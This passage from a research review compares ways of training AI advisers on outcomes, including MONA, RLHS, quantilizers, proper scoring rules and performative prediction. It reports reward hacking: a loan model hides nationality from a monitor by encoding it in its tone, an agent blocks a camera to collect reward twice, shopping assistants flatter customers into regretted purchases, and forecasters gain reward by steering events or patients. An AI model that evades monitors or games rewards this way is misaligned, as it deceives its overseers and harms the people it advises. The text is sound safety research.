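where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Nothing that happens afterwards changes the score for that action. This amounts to setting the discount $\gamma$ to zero, except that the overseer's approval still rewards planning when the overseer can see the point of the plan.

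In one of the three tests, a language model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

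Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model satisfied the monitor but still conveyed the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and its decisions scored higher than they could have without using nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as well as cash flow alone allows, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

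Another test used a small grid game in which an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed from the published data that agents used this trick in 91.5% of attempts after ordinary training and in none after MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, which is closer to what a hospital or a bank would have. With the best learned overseer, the agent also never used the trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained this agent for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so it may only have needed more training.

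MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as one persuasive but misleading answer. It also fails if the overseer's approval depends on the outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the model being trained went back to signalling nationality.

This protection also prevents the adviser from learning strategies that the overseer does not understand, even very good ones. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, and training with MONA would probably not have produced it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time and recommended closer monitoring first.

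### Rating advice after its consequences

Unlike MONA, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes consequences in the judgement. It addresses advice that pleases clients at first and disappoints them later. People who rate an adviser at the end of a conversation base their rating on what they expect to happen, and the adviser can raise those expectations.

The researchers trained shopping assistants on feedback from a language model that played the customer. In the usual method, the customer rates the assistant straight after the conversation. In RLHS, the customer decides whether to buy, sees a simulation of whether the product meets their needs, and only then rates the assistant.

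To compare the two, the team recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. They scored true benefit as −1 if the person bought a product that lacked the feature they needed and 0 if they bought nothing. If the person bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
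| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants equally until they found out what they had bought, so their first impressions didn't show which assistant served them better.

The team also tested the method on restaurant and course recommendations, but not on medicine or finance, where the simulation would be much harder to build. In a shop, a program can look up whether a television has the right screen. A medical simulator would have to predict what a treatment does to a patient, and hospital records often cannot show that. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator is still useful, because the adviser's words cannot influence its errors. The adviser therefore can't use persuasion to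 improve its rating, but if the simulator exaggerates a drug's benefits, training will still favour the drug.

Farquhar and colleagues object that judging actions by their consequences brings back multi-step tricks, as it did in their loan test. They would rather judge actions by foresight and deal with flattery in other ways. The dispute matters most for long courses of treatment, where early steps can influence later results. For a single recommendation with an easily checked result, the evidence for RLHS is stronger.

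### Limits on how far training can go

Training on an imperfect reward often helps before it does harm, so designers can try to stop in time or keep the model close to where it started. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model on more than 100,000 questions, with a rule for stopping early and a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of itself. They also deducted reward for gibberish, because some versions had begun to switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence. These measures made garbled answers less common, but the team did not test them separately, so it is unclear how much the limits on training contributed.

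Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", proposed in 2015, limits how much more likely a misleading proxy can make a harmful action. It starts with the actions a trusted person might take and the probability of each. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a tenth of the total probability, and chooses among those at random in proportion to their original probabilities. No action can therefore become more than ten times as likely as it was for the trusted person. If doctors' ordinary choices cause some unnoticed harm to one patient in 10,000, the quantilizer's choices will cause that harm to at most one in 1,000, however misleading the proxy is.

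A reward can also be capped. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests using a measure to set a standard rather than trying to maximise it. An adviser that earns its full reward once systolic pressure is below 130 gains nothing by lowering it until the patient faints. But it also has no reason to help patients who are far from that threshold, which is the weakness of Medicare's payment targets.

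Methods that keep an adviser close to its starting point can also preserve the mistakes in that starting point. If the adviser starts from current medical practice and doctors routinely give a harmful drug, the adviser will probably recommend it too.

### Several measures at once

Combining measures addresses gaps in any single one. Manheim points out that even a rather inaccurate second measure can help if the behaviour that raises it conflicts with the behaviour that games the first. For example, an adviser rewarded for low blood pressure could also lose reward when patients faint.

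The way a designer combines measures can change which advice earns the higher reward. Suppose one treatment plan scores 10 for blood pressure and 2 for avoiding side effects, while another scores 6 and 5. Adding the scores favours the first plan, 12 to 11, because success on one measure makes up for failure on the other. Rewarding the lower of the two scores favours the second plan, 5 to 2. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to both formulas, because each still produces a single simplified reward. Adding components also gives an adviser more measures to game, as Xiao and colleagues found when their trading model filled its reports with padding that satisfied the format rewards.

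Manheim also recommends keeping some measures secret. For an AI adviser, a developer could train on blood pressure and symptoms, then check the result against hospital admissions, which training never uses. This works only while the developer doesn't use admissions to choose between versions. If the developer picks the version with the best admissions score out of 100, part of that score will be due to luck, as with the best of 100 backtests. Secrecy also makes a system harder to trust, because people cannot see the standards it is held to.

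### Trials before deployment

A randomised trial addresses the failures that come from learning from records, including confounding by severity and inflated estimates of how well an untried policy would work. Sicker patients are equally likely to be in either group, so the comparison is fair without adjustment, provided the researchers also count patients whose doctors ignored the advice.

A trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%. A company could also weaken a trial without falsifying anything. It could count a surrogate marker instead of deaths, or run several trials and publish only the best result. It could also update the model afterwards, so that the published result describes a version that hospitals no longer use.

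Trials work less well in finance because skill can take many years to show, and because a trial that follows clients' accounts would not measure losses to other investors.

### The case for outcomes

The experts who judge an adviser's reasoning can all be wrong at once. Before the CAST trial showed that the drugs killed people, a reviewer would have approved of suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Guidelines in rich countries also recommended rapid fluids for children in shock. In 2011 the FEAST trial tested this on 3,141 severely ill children in East Africa. Within 48 hours, about 10.5% of those who received rapid fluids had died, compared with 7.3% of those who did not. Few experts had expected this result, though it may not apply everywhere because the hospitals had little intensive care.

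Such reversals are common. Vinay Prasad and colleagues reported in 2013 that over ten years the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 contradicted the practice and 138 supported it. Journals tend to publish surprising results, so the true error rate is probably lower, but it would have to be far lower for expert approval to be a safe substitute for counting deaths.

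Reviewers of investment advice have a similar weakness. If the market has already reacted to the news, as Dehkordi and colleagues found, a reviewer who rewards a correct reading of it would keep rewarding worthless advice.

The defenders of outcome rewards have other good arguments. A score for reasoning is also a proxy, so the theorem about hackable rewards applies to it as much as to survival. An eloquent argument can mislead a judge, but it cannot change whether a patient lived. Gaming is also not inevitable, since performance on the true goal rose and then fell in only about a fifth of cases in the artificial worlds of Karwowski and colleagues. And Silver and Sutton are right that a system trained on expert approval will not find a better treatment that no expert would approve.

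However, the medical reversals support outcome measurement more than outcome training. Doctors learned the true effects of those treatments because researchers had assigned patients to them at random. An adviser trained on survival in ordinary hospital records could have made the same mistake as the reviewers. Outcomes are most valuable as a training signal when the data also shows what would have happened under different advice. Forecasting comes close to meeting that condition because the forecast doesn't change the event.

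### Rewards for honest probabilities

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reward that depends on the stated probability and on what happened. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), the rule $S$ is proper if no forecast $F$ can expect a higher score than the true probabilities $P$:

$$\bar S(F,P)\le \bar S(P,P)$$

where $\bar S(F,P)$ is the average score of forecast $F$ when outcomes follow $P$. The rule is strictly proper if every false forecast scores lower on average.

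A reward of minus the squared error, $-(p-y)^2$, is strictly proper. Here $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is $q$, the average reward is

$$-\left[q(1-q)+(p-q)^2\right]$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when $p=q$. For an event with a 70% chance, saying 70% earns −0.21 on average, saying 50% or 90% earns −0.25, and saying 100% earns −0.30.

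Rules that look similar can reward exaggeration. If the reward is minus the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$, and the true probability is 70%, honestly reporting 70% averages −0.42, while reporting 100% averages −0.30.

Luck affects each score under a proper scoring rule, but dishonest forecasts gain no advantage from it over many questions. When the reward is market returns, the adviser that takes the most hidden risk can score best. Squared error also ranges only from 0 to 1, so no single event can dominate training as one hugely profitable trade can.

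### Forecasters trained on real events

Upgrading to a stronger general model does not reliably produce better probabilities. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested several versions of Claude and Qwen on 3,000 resolved questions without search access. Newer and higher-tier versions of Claude were not significantly better, so training on outcomes may still help.

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones, with news headlines from before each forecast date. They used each question only once, in date order, because the model would have started to memorise the answers on a second pass. On 1,265 later questions, combining seven of the model's forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for o1, a much larger OpenAI model. Market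 prices scored 0.151. The trained model's probabilities were also closer than o1's to how often the events actually happened.

Even with a strictly proper rule, training can go wrong. A common method compares several forecasts for the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, proved that this changes which forecast training favours. If outcome $k$ has true probability $q(k)$ and the rewards under that outcome have a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$, the forecasts move approximately towards

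$$\tilde q(k)=\frac{q(k)/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q(j)/\sigma_j}$$

Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 10%. The difference in reward between saying 9% and 11% is 0.036 if the event happens, but only 0.004 if it doesn't. This ninefold difference gives rare events their proper weight, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Training then pulls the forecasts from 10% towards about 1.2%, and the pull gets stronger as they fall.

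Turtel and colleagues saw this overconfidence in practice. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1. Ye and colleagues found that removing the division improved the probabilities but barely changed the share of correct top choices, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

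Ye and colleagues trained a model on 1,028 events to search for evidence and forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. Training lowered its error from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score for several possible outcomes. A version trained on one date per event scored 0.668. Most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, and a smaller part from finding better articles. Three other models made slightly better forecasts when they read the articles this model had found.

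*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 265 questions the market considered uncertain, its trained 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, scored 0.256 (lower is better). But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, which none of the models tested beat. The crowd scored 0.189. Better evidence for training is that calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

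These results show that outcome rewards can improve models' probability estimates, though none of these models has beaten the market price. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on live events. It forecasts outcomes before they are known and learns from them as they arrive, so it cannot have memorized them in earlier training.

### When a forecast changes the event

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the forecaster can, the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not honest.

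Suppose a widely read adviser publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money in response. The chance of failure is 30% if the adviser says 0%, and rises linearly to 80% if it says 100%. The honest forecast is 60%, because publishing it makes the chance of failure 60%. The average reward for that forecast is −0.24. The average reward for announcing that the bank will certainly fail is −0.20, which is higher because the panic makes the result easier to predict. Training would favour the false forecast, and more banks would fail.

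Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when a forecaster has limited influence over the outcome of a yes-or-no question, a designer can choose a scoring rule under which the highest-scoring forecast is as close to honest as desired. No rule can guarantee this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

Treatment advice has a further problem, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. Suppose 60% of patients survive with treatment A and 10% with treatment B, and the doctor chooses the treatment with the higher forecast. An honest adviser leads the doctor to choose A and receives an average reward of −0.24. An adviser that forecasts 5% for A and 10% for B leads the doctor to choose B and receives −0.09. No patient receives A, so no outcome exposes the false forecast. Although the rule is strictly proper, it rewards the adviser for steering patients to the worse treatment,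 because the outcome of B is easier to predict.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two ways round this. The first is for the decision maker to choose actions at random, giving each one some chance of being chosen, so that any forecast might be tested. This has the same ethical limit as a randomised trial, since no doctor should give a patient a treatment known to be bad to keep an adviser honest. The second is to use several forecasters and score each one against the others. A forecaster who steers the doctor towards a predictable result then makes the task easier for all of them, and so gains no advantage.

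### When to train on outcomes and when to test with them

How heavily training should reward outcomes depends on whether the adviser can affect them, how soon they arrive and how much they are due to luck.

| Use of outcomes | Conditions | Examples | What else the adviser needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train and test | Results arrive for many separate cases, and the adviser cannot affect them | Whether a company will miss its profit forecast; whether a law will pass | A proper scoring rule, and new questions for testing |
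| Test only | The advice changes the result, but a trial can compare people with and without it | Doses for sepsis; treatment for high blood pressure | Process supervision during training, and a new trial after major changes |
| Neither | Results are too rare, too late or too noisy | Losses in a market crash; the effect of a prevention plan after 30 years | Limits on what the adviser can recommend, and expert judgement of its reasoning |

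Diagnosis from old cases falls between the first two rows. The adviser cannot change a recorded diagnosis, so the record can help train the adviser. But the record cannot show whether the adviser would order the right tests for a live patient. Training must therefore also reward the workup, and a hospital still needs a trial.

Choosing shares for a small investor resembles the first row of the table in that the investor's trades do not move prices. But most of each result is luck, and a reward for profit encourages hidden risk. A safer design would separate the forecast from the decision. Developers could train a model to estimate the probabilities of different price moves, score its estimates with a proper scoring rule, and turn them into a portfolio using a fixed formula and the client's risk limits. The forecasting model would then get no extra reward for taking risks.

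That separation is harder in medicine because the model can hide a false forecast by steering the patient to a different treatment. The design also cannot make a model forecast well when little about the outcome is predictable, as Dehkordi and colleagues found with their model trained on actual price moves.
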